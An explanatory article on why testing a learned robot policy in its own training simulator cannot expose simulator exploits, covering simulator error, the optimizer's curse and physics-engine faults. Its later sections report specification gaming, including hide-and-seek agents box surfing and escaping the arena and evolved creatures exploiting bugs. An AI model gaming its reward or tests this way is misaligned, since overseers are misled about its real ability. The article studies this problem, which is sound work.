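# Why testing a learned policy in its own training simulator cannot expose simulator exploits

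## How robot policies are trained and tested in simulation

Many robots that walk, grasp or fly now run on policies, which are learned rules that turn a robot's observations, such as joint angles and body tilt, into actions, such as motor commands. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program lets the robot try actions, scores the results, and adjusts the policy to score higher. They usually run these trials in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move. A policy's training simulator is the simulator, with all its settings, in which engineers optimized the policy.

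Simulators only approximate physics, so a policy can do well in simulation and badly on the real machine. Some of what it has learned may work only because the simulator is wrong. The first test of a finished policy is still usually in the simulator it was trained in. A four-legged robot learning to walk illustrates both the training and the test.

### The training loop

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a policy to walk the four-legged robot ANYmal across slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles at a commanded speed and heading. The policy is a neural network that runs fifty times per simulated second. Its inputs are the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the joint positions and velocities, its previous action, and 108 measurements of the height of the ground nearby. It outputs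 a target position for each joint, which a simple controller converts into motor torques.

The simulator then computes the robot's state a fiftieth of a second later, and the program assigns a reward, a single number. For ANYmal the reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main term compares the commanded horizontal velocity with the actual one using exp(−error²/0.25), so a perfect match gives 1 and an error of half a metre per second gives about 0.37. Bouncing, high torques, jerky commands and knocks to the knees or shins reduce the reward, and longer steps increase it. An episode ends when the robot falls on its body or after 20 seconds. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) list the whole cycle in *mjlab*, a software framework for this kind of training: act, simulate, check for termination, compute the reward, reset the fallen robots, issue new commands, apply disturbances such as pushes,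 and observe again.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, or its average over many episodes. In symbols, for a policy π,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything random in the episode, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With the ANYmal value of 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60% of an immediate one.

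Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots in parallel, all running the same policy. After every 24 steps, an optimizer used the 98,304 recorded steps from all the robots to change the network's weights slightly. The optimizer, a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization, made actions that had turned out better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. Robots that crossed their patch of ground moved on to a harder one. Training ended after 1,500 updates.

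The team never specified a gait. The policy always settled on a trot, often with oddities such as a dragging leg, and the team had to adjust the reward weights to remove them. The optimizer is guided only by the reward, so it reinforces whatever raises the return in the simulator.

### Why engineers use simulation

Those 1,500 updates used about 147 million steps, or 34 days of continuous walking and falling for a single robot. The computation took under 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Training on a real ANYmal would also have required someone to pick the robot up after each fall and repair it occasionally.

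The main reasons to use simulation are speed and cost, followed by safety. NVIDIA (2025) points out in *Isaac Lab* that high-speed collisions and hardware failures are hard to reproduce physically and put equipment and people at risk. A simulator can also reset instantly, and Liu notes in *Sim2Real Robot Learning* that it gives access to quantities that are hard to measure on a real robot, such as exact contact forces. Simulated experiments are also repeatable, which real ones never fully are.

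The scale has grown since 2021. On eight graphics processors, *Isaac Lab* reaches more than 900,000 steps per second on a grasping task and 1.6 million on opening a drawer, including learning time. The method for training walking has changed less. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 8,192 simulated copies of a smaller robot, the Unitree Go2, with the same fifty decisions per second. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) trained a policy for the Unitree Go1 in about three hours on one consumer graphics card.

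### How a physics engine takes a step

The physics engine is the part of the simulator that computes motion. Some teams instead use a learned simulator, a neural network trained to predict what happens next. A physics engine approximates continuous motion by advancing in small time steps. Between two decisions of the ANYmal policy, the engine takes four steps of 0.005 seconds, while in the Go1 set-up it takes ten steps of 0.002 seconds.

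At each step, as Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, describe it, the engine does three jobs. It finds which bodies are touching, computes the forces between them, and updates the velocities and positions. For a robot in mid-air the second job drops out and the velocity update is simple:

M·v(next) = M·v(now) + (τ − b)·Δt.

Here M holds the masses and inertias, v the velocities, τ the motor torques, b the forces from gravity and rotation, and Δt the length of the step. The engine treats the forces as constant during the step.

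Contact is much harder to simulate, and a walking robot is in contact with the ground nearly all the time. The usual theory of rigid contact has three rules. First, surfaces can push each other apart but never pull, and they push only while they touch. Second, friction in any direction can't exceed the pressing force times the friction coefficient. Third, when a foot slides, friction acts directly against the sliding. The force on a foot therefore switches on abruptly at touchdown, and the force on each foot depends on the forces on the others. Solving for all the forces together under all three rules is slow and sometimes fails, so most engines relax one of the rules.

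MuJoCo, an engine popular in reinforcement learning research, softens contact by letting bodies overlap slightly and increasing the force as the overlap grows. This softness makes the equations easier to solve, but Le Lidec and colleagues find no physical justification for the amount MuJoCo uses. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) reports non-physical artifacts when these soft contacts slip.

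How much the choice of contact model matters depends on the ground the robot walks on. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a small quadruped with several contact models, using the same conventional (not learned) controller each time. On flat ground with good grip, the robot's speed was almost the same under every model. On bumpy ground with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the speeds soon diverged, so at most one of them can be right.

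### Three sources of simulator error

Roboticists call the mismatch between a simulated environment and the real one the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, keep it apart from the difference in score that it produces for a given policy, and the distinction is worth keeping. The simulator error of a policy π is that difference in score:

simulator error = J_sim(π) − J_real(π),

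the policy's expected score in the simulator minus its expected score in reality. It is positive when the simulated score is the higher one. Two policies can have very different errors in the same simulator, because they visit different states and rely on different parts of the physics. The error has three main sources.

A simulator with **wrong parameters** has equations of the right form but a wrong number in them, for instance for the robot's mass, the friction of the floor or the delay between command and movement. *LoComposition*, a 2026 study of the Unitree Go2, compares two walking policies, one trained to save energy and one not. Adding a control delay of 20 milliseconds to the simulation raised the velocity error from 0.19 to 0.26 for the energy-saving policy and from 0.17 to 0.47 for the other. An engineer who left out that delay would have wrongly ranked the second policy slightly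 ahead on velocity tracking.

A **structural error** is a fault in the simulator's equations or code that no choice of parameters removes. For example, when friction has the same limit in every direction, the permitted forces form a round cone. Some engines replace the cone with a four-sided pyramid, because flat sides make the problem easier to solve. The computed friction then drifts towards the pyramid's corners. When Le Lidec and colleagues slid a simulated cube across a plane under this approximation, the cube veered off its straight line. Changing the friction coefficient doesn't remove the error, because it changes only the pyramid's width.

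Motors are the more familiar case for walking robots. Textbook motor equations leave out much of what real motors and gears do. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz struggled to get policies to work on the Go1 until they replaced those equations with a small neural network fitted to recordings from the robot. ANYmal's motors contain springs, and its training simulator used a similar network.

**Numerical error** arises because the computer only approximates the solution, even when the equations and parameters are correct. Its size depends partly on the time step. Under the update rule above, with the new velocity then used to move the body, an object dropped from rest falls about 2.5 centimetres too far in its first second if the step is 0.005 seconds, and about 1 centimetre too far if the step is 0.002 seconds. Larger steps can cause more serious errors. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a 2026 survey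 of robot hands, cites an early comparison in which engines run with steps too large to be stable "effectively simulate a different physics model" and can no longer hold a grasped object.

The other cause is the solver, the routine that finds the contact forces by repeated approximation, up to a set number of iterations. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000-kilogram cube stacked on a one-gram cube. Solvers that handle one contact at a time reached their iteration limit before finding an answer, and the cubes moved unrealistically. The example is extreme, but one of these solvers also sometimes failed to converge for the quadruped on bumpy ground. Frameworks such as mjlab check for infinite or undefined values and stop the affected robots, but this check misses results that are finite but inaccurate.

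The boundaries between the three are not always sharp. One common relaxation of the contact rules makes a sliding object hover above the floor. This is a structural fault, but the height is proportional to the time step. With steps of 0.005 seconds, an object sliding at one metre per second with a friction coefficient of 0.5 hovers 2.5 millimetres above the floor.

Simulators also model sensors imperfectly. On the real ANYmal, the map of ground heights built from laser scans was much worse than the simulated one. This made the robot less robust, so Rudin and colleagues lowered its maximum commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second.

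Engineers try to reduce all of these differences between simulation and reality. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues transferred a trot and gallop from simulation to a real quadruped by measuring the robot's physical properties, modelling its motors and simulating its delays. Most teams also randomly vary friction, mass and similar settings during training, which is called domain randomization. These methods make the differences smaller, but no one has eliminated them.

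### The test after training

When training ends, engineers switch off the optimizer and run the frozen policy again. They usually do this with a fresh-seed test, which runs the policy in the training simulator from new random starting conditions. A seed is the number that initializes a program's random-number generator. It determines everything random in an episode, such as the robot's starting pose, its commands, the bumps in the terrain and the timing of pushes. New seeds put the policy in situations that differ at least slightly from those it met in training.

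Rudin and colleagues tested their ANYmal policy in simulation on the same types of terrain it had trained on. They commanded each robot to cross at 0.75 metres per second, with a small random sideways speed, and counted a success when it got across without its body touching anything. The policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time on stairs with steps up to 20 centimetres high, the highest it had trained on, but it could not climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees.

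This team went on to the real robot, but others stop at the simulator. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* describes a 2025 project that trained and evaluated policies for a later ANYmal model entirely in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, including evaluation on a final track of thirteen terrain segments. Other projects use the simulated test as a check before moving to hardware. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, a 2026 paper, describes a control loop that is identical in simulation and on the robot, so that engineers can test the policy thoroughly before transferring it.

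The fresh-seed test is good at detecting one failure, memorization. A policy trained on only a few starting conditions can memorize what to do in each of them and learn little else. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, measured this overfitting as the average return on the training seeds minus the average return on 100 test seeds.

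On Acrobot, a simple task with a swinging two-link arm, policies overfitted when they had very few training seeds, and about ten seeds were enough to prevent this. A simulated arm throwing a ball into a box needed about five. When the researchers put out five boxes and told the policy which one to aim for, it still overfitted with 100 training seeds. In another experiment, they randomly scrambled the reward, and policies trained on a single seed still learned it, which would have looked like success in a test on that seed alone. Memorizing particular starts is much less of a danger with thousands of robots and constantly changing terrain, as in the ANYmal training, but testing on new seeds takes little compute and would reveal the problem.

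The average return over fresh seeds is an unbiased estimate of J_sim(π), the policy's expected score in the training simulator, provided that nobody used those seeds to choose the policy. Running enough episodes makes the estimate as precise as needed. A success rate of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points over 1,000 independent episodes and about 0.07 over 100,000.

Some teams also test on scenes or parameter values outside the training range. Zhang and colleagues call this out-of-task generalization, and they call what new seeds measure within-task generalization. *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations*, a 2025 study of a two-legged robot, extended key terrain parameters 20% beyond the training range, and success stayed high on most terrains, including hills and square steps. Such a result is evidence that the policy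 has some margin and does not depend on one exact step height or slope. However, a test that changes only the terrain or the parameters still uses the training engine to compute contacts.

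## Why a high score in the training simulator cannot separate skill from exploits

A fresh-seed test can measure a policy's simulated score, J_sim(π), as precisely as an engineer likes, but what matters for the robot is its real score, J_real(π). With e(π) for the simulator error, the definition rearranges to

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π).

A simulator exploit is behaviour that gains simulated score from a simulator error and loses that score in reality. It raises e(π) without raising J_real(π). A test that measures only the sum of these two terms can't show how much each contributes. A walking policy that crosses simulated stairs 83% of the time may do the same on real stairs, or it may manage 60% there and get the other 23 points from the way the engine computes contact.

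### What more test episodes measure

The average score over n fresh episodes is

J_real(π) + e(π) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and σ is the spread of scores between episodes. The other two terms don't change with n, so the average settles on J_sim(π), error included. The simulator's mistakes may help the policy in some episodes and hurt it in others, but e(π) is already the average over all of them.

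A small error at each step does not guarantee a small e(π). *Memphis* (2026), which describes a simulated purchasing task for AI agents, bounds the difference between simulated and real scores using the one-step errors in the situations that the agent reaches. A one-step error is the largest difference between any next-step event's probability in the simulator and its probability in reality. In the standard form of such a bound, |e(π)| is at most the maximum score times the sum of the average one-step errors over the episode. If a 20-second walking episode has 1,000 decisions and the one-step error is 0.001 at each, the bound equals the whole range of the score and rules out no possible value of e(π).

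That is a worst case, and e(π) may be far smaller. The bound is still useful because it counts only the simulator's errors in situations that the policy visits, and training changes which situations those are.

### What selection does to the error

Training picks one policy out of a huge number of possible ones, and it picks by simulated score. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest simulated score and π* the one that would do best in reality. Since π̂ wins in the simulator,

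J_sim(π̂) ≥ J_sim(π*).

Splitting each side into real score and error gives

J_real(π̂) + e(π̂) ≥ J_real(π*) + e(π*),

and moving terms across gives the selection inequality:

e(π̂) − e(π*) ≥ J_real(π*) − J_real(π̂) ≥ 0.

The last step holds because no policy performs better than π* in reality. So if π̂'s real success rate is ten points lower than π*'s, its simulator error must be at least ten points higher than π*'s. A fresh-seed test can't reveal this loss, because π̂ does score at least as well as π* in the simulator.

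Training rarely finds the exact maximum. If the trained policy scores δ below π* in the simulator, the middle term of the inequality shrinks by δ and the rest of the argument still holds.

The inequality only compares two errors, so it doesn't imply that e(π̂) is positive. Suppose a simulator makes a task too hard. The best real policy succeeds 80% of the time in reality and 60% in simulation, while another policy succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 65% in simulation. Training picks the second policy. Its error is −5 points, meaning its simulated score is too low, but its real success rate is still ten points below that of the best policy.

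The inequality also does not show that anything went wrong. When every policy has the same error, however large, the policy that scores highest in the simulator is still the best one in reality. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition for this kind of success, which is that the best action in every state must be the same in the simulator as in reality, even if what happens next differs. An inaccurate simulator can meet that condition, and a simulator that predicts better can produce a policy that performs worse. Finding an error in a simulator is therefore not enough to show that a policy exploits it.

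### The optimizer's curse

Even if the errors are unbiased, meaning that they average zero for each policy, the winner's score is too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for any decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate.

In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, and the bias comes from picking the highest. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

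Real differences between the options reduce the effect, because the choice then depends on luck less often. The original paper overstated this reduction. In 2007, after a consultant noticed a mistake in their simulation model, Smith and Winkler published a correction with substantially larger disappointments. When the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time but should still expect a disappointment of 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported.

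The general proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in two lines, and in the terms used here it amounts to averaging the selection inequality over the errors. Which policy is best in reality doesn't depend on the simulator, so the average of e(π*) is zero. What remains is

average of e(π̂) ≥ average of J_real(π*) − J_real(π̂) ≥ 0.

On average, then, the top-scoring policy's simulated score exceeds its real score by at least as much as its real score falls short of the best available policy's real score. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call a closely related overestimate the simulation optimization bias.

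Any given simulator has fixed errors, so "unbiased" here refers to an average over the errors it might have had, as far as an engineer knows. Those errors may not average zero, and a simulator that makes walking too easy for every policy inflates scores further.

The bias also depends on how correlated the errors are. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share an ingredient, and an error in it raises or lowers them all together without affecting the choice. They consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks it. If the errors are identical, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears. Policies tested in one simulator share many ingredients, such as the friction of the floor, so the curse acts on the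 part of the error that differs between them.

### A thousand policies

Suppose training produces 1,000 policies whose real success rates are normally distributed, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error to each rate, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. An engineer picks the policy with the highest simulated success rate.

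The simulated rates have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.07 points. The largest of n independent draws falls below a given value with probability F^n, where F is the probability that a single draw does. For 1,000 normal draws, this puts the largest 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average. The winner's simulated success rate therefore averages about 60 + 3.24 × 7.07, or 83%.

Half of the variance in simulated scores comes from real differences and half from simulator error. On average, half of the winner's 23-point lead over the mean is therefore also simulator error, and its real success rate is about 71%.

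The engineer now runs 10,000 fresh episodes in the simulator as a check. With that many episodes, a success rate near 83% has a standard error of 0.38 points, so the result will usually be within half a point of 83% and almost always within one. This overstates the real robot's success rate by 11 or 12 points, and running more episodes would only estimate the same 83% more precisely.

With simulator errors of 10 points instead of 5, the winner looks better and is worse:

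| Standard deviation of simulator errors | Winner's simulated success | Winner's real success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 76% | 76% |
| 5 points | 83% | 71% |
| 10 points | 96% | 67% |

In the last row, real differences account for only a fifth of the variance, so the winner's lead in reality is only a fifth of its 36-point lead in the simulator. An engineer who compared the two simulators by their best policies' scores would prefer the worse simulator.

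Selecting policies in simulation still helps in all three cases. A policy picked at random would succeed 60% of the time, and selecting with even the poor simulator raises that by seven percentage points. The simulated score is evidence of skill, but it overstates how skilled the policy is.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct for selection in randomized experiments, measures the overestimate against either the winner's own true value or the true value of the best available option. With errors of 5 points, the first measure gives about 11.5 points (83% against 71%) and the second just under 7 (83% against 76%). The difference of about 5 points is real performance that the engineer lost by picking the wrong policy. In randomized experiments, the overestimate comes from sampling noise, and a larger sample reduces it.

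Sampling noise can also inflate scores in robotics, and fresh seeds do correct for it. Suppose the engineer had estimated each policy's simulated success rate from only 100 episodes, which adds about 5 points of noise. The top policy's estimated success rate would be about 88%. Fresh episodes would lower that to about 79% by removing the error from lucky seeds, but the real rate would be about 69% because the error from the simulator would remain.

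Normally distributed errors are a mild assumption, since they make very large errors rare. A true exploit is more like a jackpot. Return to errors of 5 points, and suppose that ten of the 1,000 policies also use a fault in the contact code that adds 25 points in simulation and nothing in reality. One of those ten will almost always win, with a simulated success rate of about 96% and a real one of about 65%. One policy in a hundred is enough to decide the outcome. (Success rates can't exceed 100%, and both of the 96% figures come close enough to that limit to be approximate.)

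Large false gains of this kind occur outside robotics too. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied the common practice in business research of fitting a model to past data, using it to choose a decision rule, and then using a model again to estimate how much the rule would help. Of 55 papers they found in the journal *Management Science* that reported such improvements, all but two evaluated the rule this way. They tested the practice on assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, using synthetic data in which no assignment rule could do better than chance. The practice still produced estimated gains of around 60%.

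Many of those papers defended the practice by splitting the data, fitting one model to choose the rule and another to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues show that splitting the data removes the effect only when the models' errors are only random noise. If both models have the wrong form, they are wrong in the same places, no matter how much data each one gets. In robotics, the equivalent is fitting the friction and mass of two simulators to separate recordings and running both on the same engine. If that engine replaces the friction cone with a pyramid, both simulators will share the resulting error.

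The finding means that the original method would have produced impressive figures whether or not the refugee gains were real, so it doesn't show that the published gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the refugee-matching teams made new estimates to establish its gains without an outcome model.

### Fresh seeds as evidence

The same point can be put in terms of evidence. How far a test result should change someone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Bayes' rule gives

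odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

An engineer has a policy that scores 83% in its training simulator. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it relies on an exploit and would succeed only 60% of the time in reality, and an 80% chance that its skill is real and it would still succeed 83% of the time. The odds of an exploit are therefore 1 to 4. She runs 10,000 new episodes in the simulator and counts 8,310 successes. Both hypotheses predict an 83% success rate in simulation, so this count is equally probable under each. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4. Twelve successes in twenty trials on the real robot would give a likelihood ratio of about 19 in favour of the exploit.

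The ratio is exactly 1 only if the exploit works as often on new seeds as real skill does. Some exploits are more fragile. A policy might depend on a glitch that occurs only when the robot starts in one particular pose, and new seeds would expose it, just as they expose memorization. Training with thousands of robots and constantly changing terrain already removes these fragile exploits, because they rarely increase the reward. The exploits that survive tend to work from nearly any start, so new seeds don't expose them.

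In the example of the thousand policies, the higher a policy's simulated success rate, the larger its expected error, so a score of 83% in a field that averages 60% is a reason for doubt as well as a good sign. Smith and Winkler correct for the curse by combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the middle. With simulator errors of 5 points, the right correction halves the winner's lead over the mean, which turns 83% into the correct 71%.

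The correction works only because the example gives the average real success rate and the typical size of the errors. Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get such distributions. In robotics they have to come from experience with real robots, because running more episodes in the training simulator cannot provide them.

### Adversarial search without an adversary

Researchers often describe training as an adversarial search for a simulator's faults. The phrase suggests an opponent who knows that the simulator is wrong and means to take advantage. Nothing of the kind is necessary. The optimizer has only the simulated reward to go by. If a foot placement gains a tenth of a point because it improves balance, the update is the same as if it had gained a tenth of a point because the engine miscalculated a force. In symbols, the direction that raises the score fastest is the gradient

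∇J_sim = ∇J_real + ∇e,

and the optimizer follows the sum.

Evolutionary algorithms make it easier to see that exploiting a simulator requires no intent, because they consist of random changes and selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use them. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, in some experiments selecting those that swam fastest. His simulator used a simple integration method that was accurate for ordinary motion but built up errors during fast motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures evolved to knock the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air. The creatures' controllers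 were small networks that set the torque at each joint and contained no representation of a simulator.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, formalize the adversarial description as a game in which one player chooses a policy to maximize the gap |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| and the other adjusts the simulator to minimize that maximum. They also prove that finding the policy with the largest gap is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step measures the simulator's error there. An ordinary learning algorithm given that reward would search for the simulator's faults in the same way it normally searches for a good gait.

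Ordinary training is a milder adversary than the one in this game because it maximizes real score plus error. It favours an error only when the error raises that total, and it avoids errors that lower the score. The danger is greatest where a large false reward is easier to reach than a real one. High average accuracy gives little protection because, as Dann and colleagues note, a model can be right 99% of the time and still fail at a single transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), at most 0.2% of imagined episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in every episode in a physics engine.

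Stronger optimization makes training more likely to find any simulator errors that can be exploited for a higher score, but not every error can be. Dann and colleagues write that a powerful optimizer will inevitably exploit the tiniest inaccuracies, which is too strong as a general claim. Anand and colleagues' condition describes inaccurate simulators whose best policy is also the best one in reality, and the selection inequality allows for them.

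### How far "cannot" reaches

The argument so far covers tests that record only the score, or any other quantity that would look the same for an exploit and a real skill. It also assumes that the tester uses no other knowledge. An engineer with such knowledge can find or rule out some exploits inside the training simulator.

The simplest useful addition is a limit on the simulator's error. Suppose an engineer knows that the simulator is never wrong by more than 5 percentage points for policies of a certain kind. If such a policy succeeds 83% of the time in simulation, it must succeed at least 78% of the time in reality, and by the selection inequality, the chosen policy is within 10 points of the best. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a related guarantee about misrankings, in which a model ranks two policies in the wrong order. If the model's errors are small enough,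 there is a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead rewards may count, within which harmful misrankings stay below a chosen tolerance. In both cases, the limit on the error has to come from comparisons with reality.

A simulator logs much more than the score, and some of those logs can be checked against physical law. Le Lidec and colleagues slid a simulated cube across a plane and compared its energy with the exact value calculated from the laws of friction. Under the relaxed contact rule that makes sliding objects hover, the energy clearly differed from the exact value. The contact model of RaiSim, an engine that has produced successful walking policies, came closer but removed too little energy. Only the model that kept all three contact rules matched well.

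A walking robot has no exact curve to compare with. Erez, Tassa and Todorov point out in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* that typical robotic systems don't conserve energy or momentum, because motors add energy and friction removes it. An engineer can still check where the energy comes from. Over any stretch of an episode, the robot's energy should not rise by more than the work its motors did, and rigid ground that isn't moving should never add any. Sims's twitching swimmers would fail this check, but a policy that depends on too much grip would pass, because a floor can obey conservation of energy whether its friction coefficient is 0.4 or 0.8.

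One can also check how far the computed contact forces break the three contact rules. Le Lidec and colleagues use this as a measure of accuracy, and it shows that some solvers fail when a heavy cube is stacked on a light one. The check has to use the original rules, because an engine that relaxes a rule normally tests its solver against the relaxed version. Its log may then record success even though the forces break the original rule.

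People watching a video of a robot can use what they know about how bodies move. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The engine pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Their fitness scores were high, but anyone watching could see that no real object moves like that.

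Specialists can recognize less obvious cases. William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists saw that this was impossible and corrected their energy model, but the next run again gave excellent energies by breaking a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Fixing one exploit gives little evidence of how many others remain.

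Video is least useful for detecting a simulator exploit when the resulting behaviour looks normal. For example, if a simulator leaves out a 20-millisecond control delay, the robot's gait may look natural on screen but become unsteady on the hardware.

**A smaller time step.** This check brings in a fact from mathematics: as the time step shrinks, the computed motion approaches the exact solution of the simulator's equations. Let J_h(π) be the policy's score with time step h, and J_0(π) the score it approaches as h goes to zero. The simulator error is then

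e(π) = [J_h(π) − J_0(π)] + [J_0(π) − J_real(π)].

The first bracket is numerical error from the time step. An engineer can estimate it by running the same policy with a much smaller step and checking whether the score falls. Strictly, the smaller step makes it a different simulator, but the engine and its equations are the same. The second bracket contains the wrong parameters and the structural errors. Changing the time step doesn't affect it, because a smaller step only brings the simulation closer to its own equations.

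For the dropped object in the previous section, making the time step ten times shorter cuts the error from 2.5 centimetres to about a quarter of a centimetre. If the simulator's gravity is also 1% too strong, that adds about 5 centimetres of error at any step size.

Erez and colleagues used this method to compare five physics engines. They ran each engine with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond to get a reference trajectory, then measured how far its trajectories strayed from that reference at longer time steps. They compared only short pieces of trajectory because once two simulations of a complicated system have drifted apart, further divergence may be physically correct. For the same reason, an engineer who checks a policy this way should compare average scores over many episodes.

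Each engine has its own reference, so the method measures consistency but not accuracy. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* gives an example from Drake, a robotics engine. Drake replaces the abrupt switch between sticking and sliding with a smooth approximation, and its contact forces agree with its own equations for soft contact and smoothed friction. An engine can satisfy such equations perfectly at every step size and still not match how a real foot behaves on a real floor.

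Only some of the contact faults that Le Lidec and colleagues studied change with the time step. A smaller step exposes the hovering of sliding objects, even though a relaxed contact rule causes it. The sideways drift from the friction pyramid remains, and so does the softness of MuJoCo's contacts. When Le Lidec and colleagues made contacts soft along the ground as well as into it, a simulated quadruped's feet moved slightly back and forth where dry friction should have held them still.

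The evolved creatures also differ in how a shorter time step would have affected them. Cheney's vibrating robots depended on a long time step, and a shorter one would have stopped them from sinking into the ground undetected. It would also have slowed Sims's swimmers, but it might not have affected the jumpers, whose flight came from a bug in the collision code.

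## Hide-and-seek agents and the link to specification gaming

The evolved swimmers and jumpers existed only in simulation, and nobody planned to build them. The same is true of the agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a 2019 experiment by the AI company OpenAI. Some of their winning moves relied on physics that no real player could use. Whether those moves count as errors depends on what the simulator is meant to represent.

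### The game and its six strategies

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes games of hide-and-seek between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an 18-metre square arena, simulated in MuJoCo. The arena contained random walls and rooms, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Each agent was a sphere that could push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab a nearby object, and lock an object so that the other team couldn't move it.

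Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. After that, the hiders received a reward of +1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. An agent that went too far outside the arena received −10. Agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

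The two teams trained against each other, so each improvement on one side made the task harder for the other. Both trained with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used for ANYmal. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes the hiders were building shelters out of locked boxes. After another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million later the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there.

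Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end there. But after a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

This "box surfing" works because a push acts directly on the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If an agent stands on a box, grabs it and pushes itself forward, the box moves with it. A person on a real box would have nothing to push against except the box. The energy check from the previous section would not flag the move, because the box and its rider gain no more energy than the push supplies. A momentum check would flag it, because no opposite force acts on the floor, but it would also flag every ordinary move in the game.

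The agents also exploited other weaknesses. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, that the earliest arena had no boundary, so hiders grabbed a movable wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. Hiders also learned to force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at a certain angle, which put it out of the seekers' reach. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's announcement, seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

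### When a strategy counts as an error

Simulator error is the simulated score minus the real score. Hide-and-seek has no real score, because the game exists only in the simulator and no robot was going to play it. Box surfing is therefore not a simulator exploit by the definition used so far. The seekers that surfed did find more hiders.

Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of six strategies that show how competition can produce increasingly complex behaviour, but they also list it among unwanted behaviours that exploit small inaccuracies in the environment. These judgments are compatible because surfing is a good move in the game but not one of the skills relevant to humans in a physical world that the researchers also hoped to produce.

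In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues call such exploitation an interesting observation when a study takes place entirely in simulation, but highly undesirable when the policy is meant for a robot. A strategy is an error only in comparison with something outside the simulator, either the world the simulator is supposed to match or the outcome its designers wanted.

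The broader problem is usually called specification gaming, or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their "specification" includes both the reward and the training environment, so the term covers errors in either one, even when the other is correct.

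### A wrong reward or a wrong world

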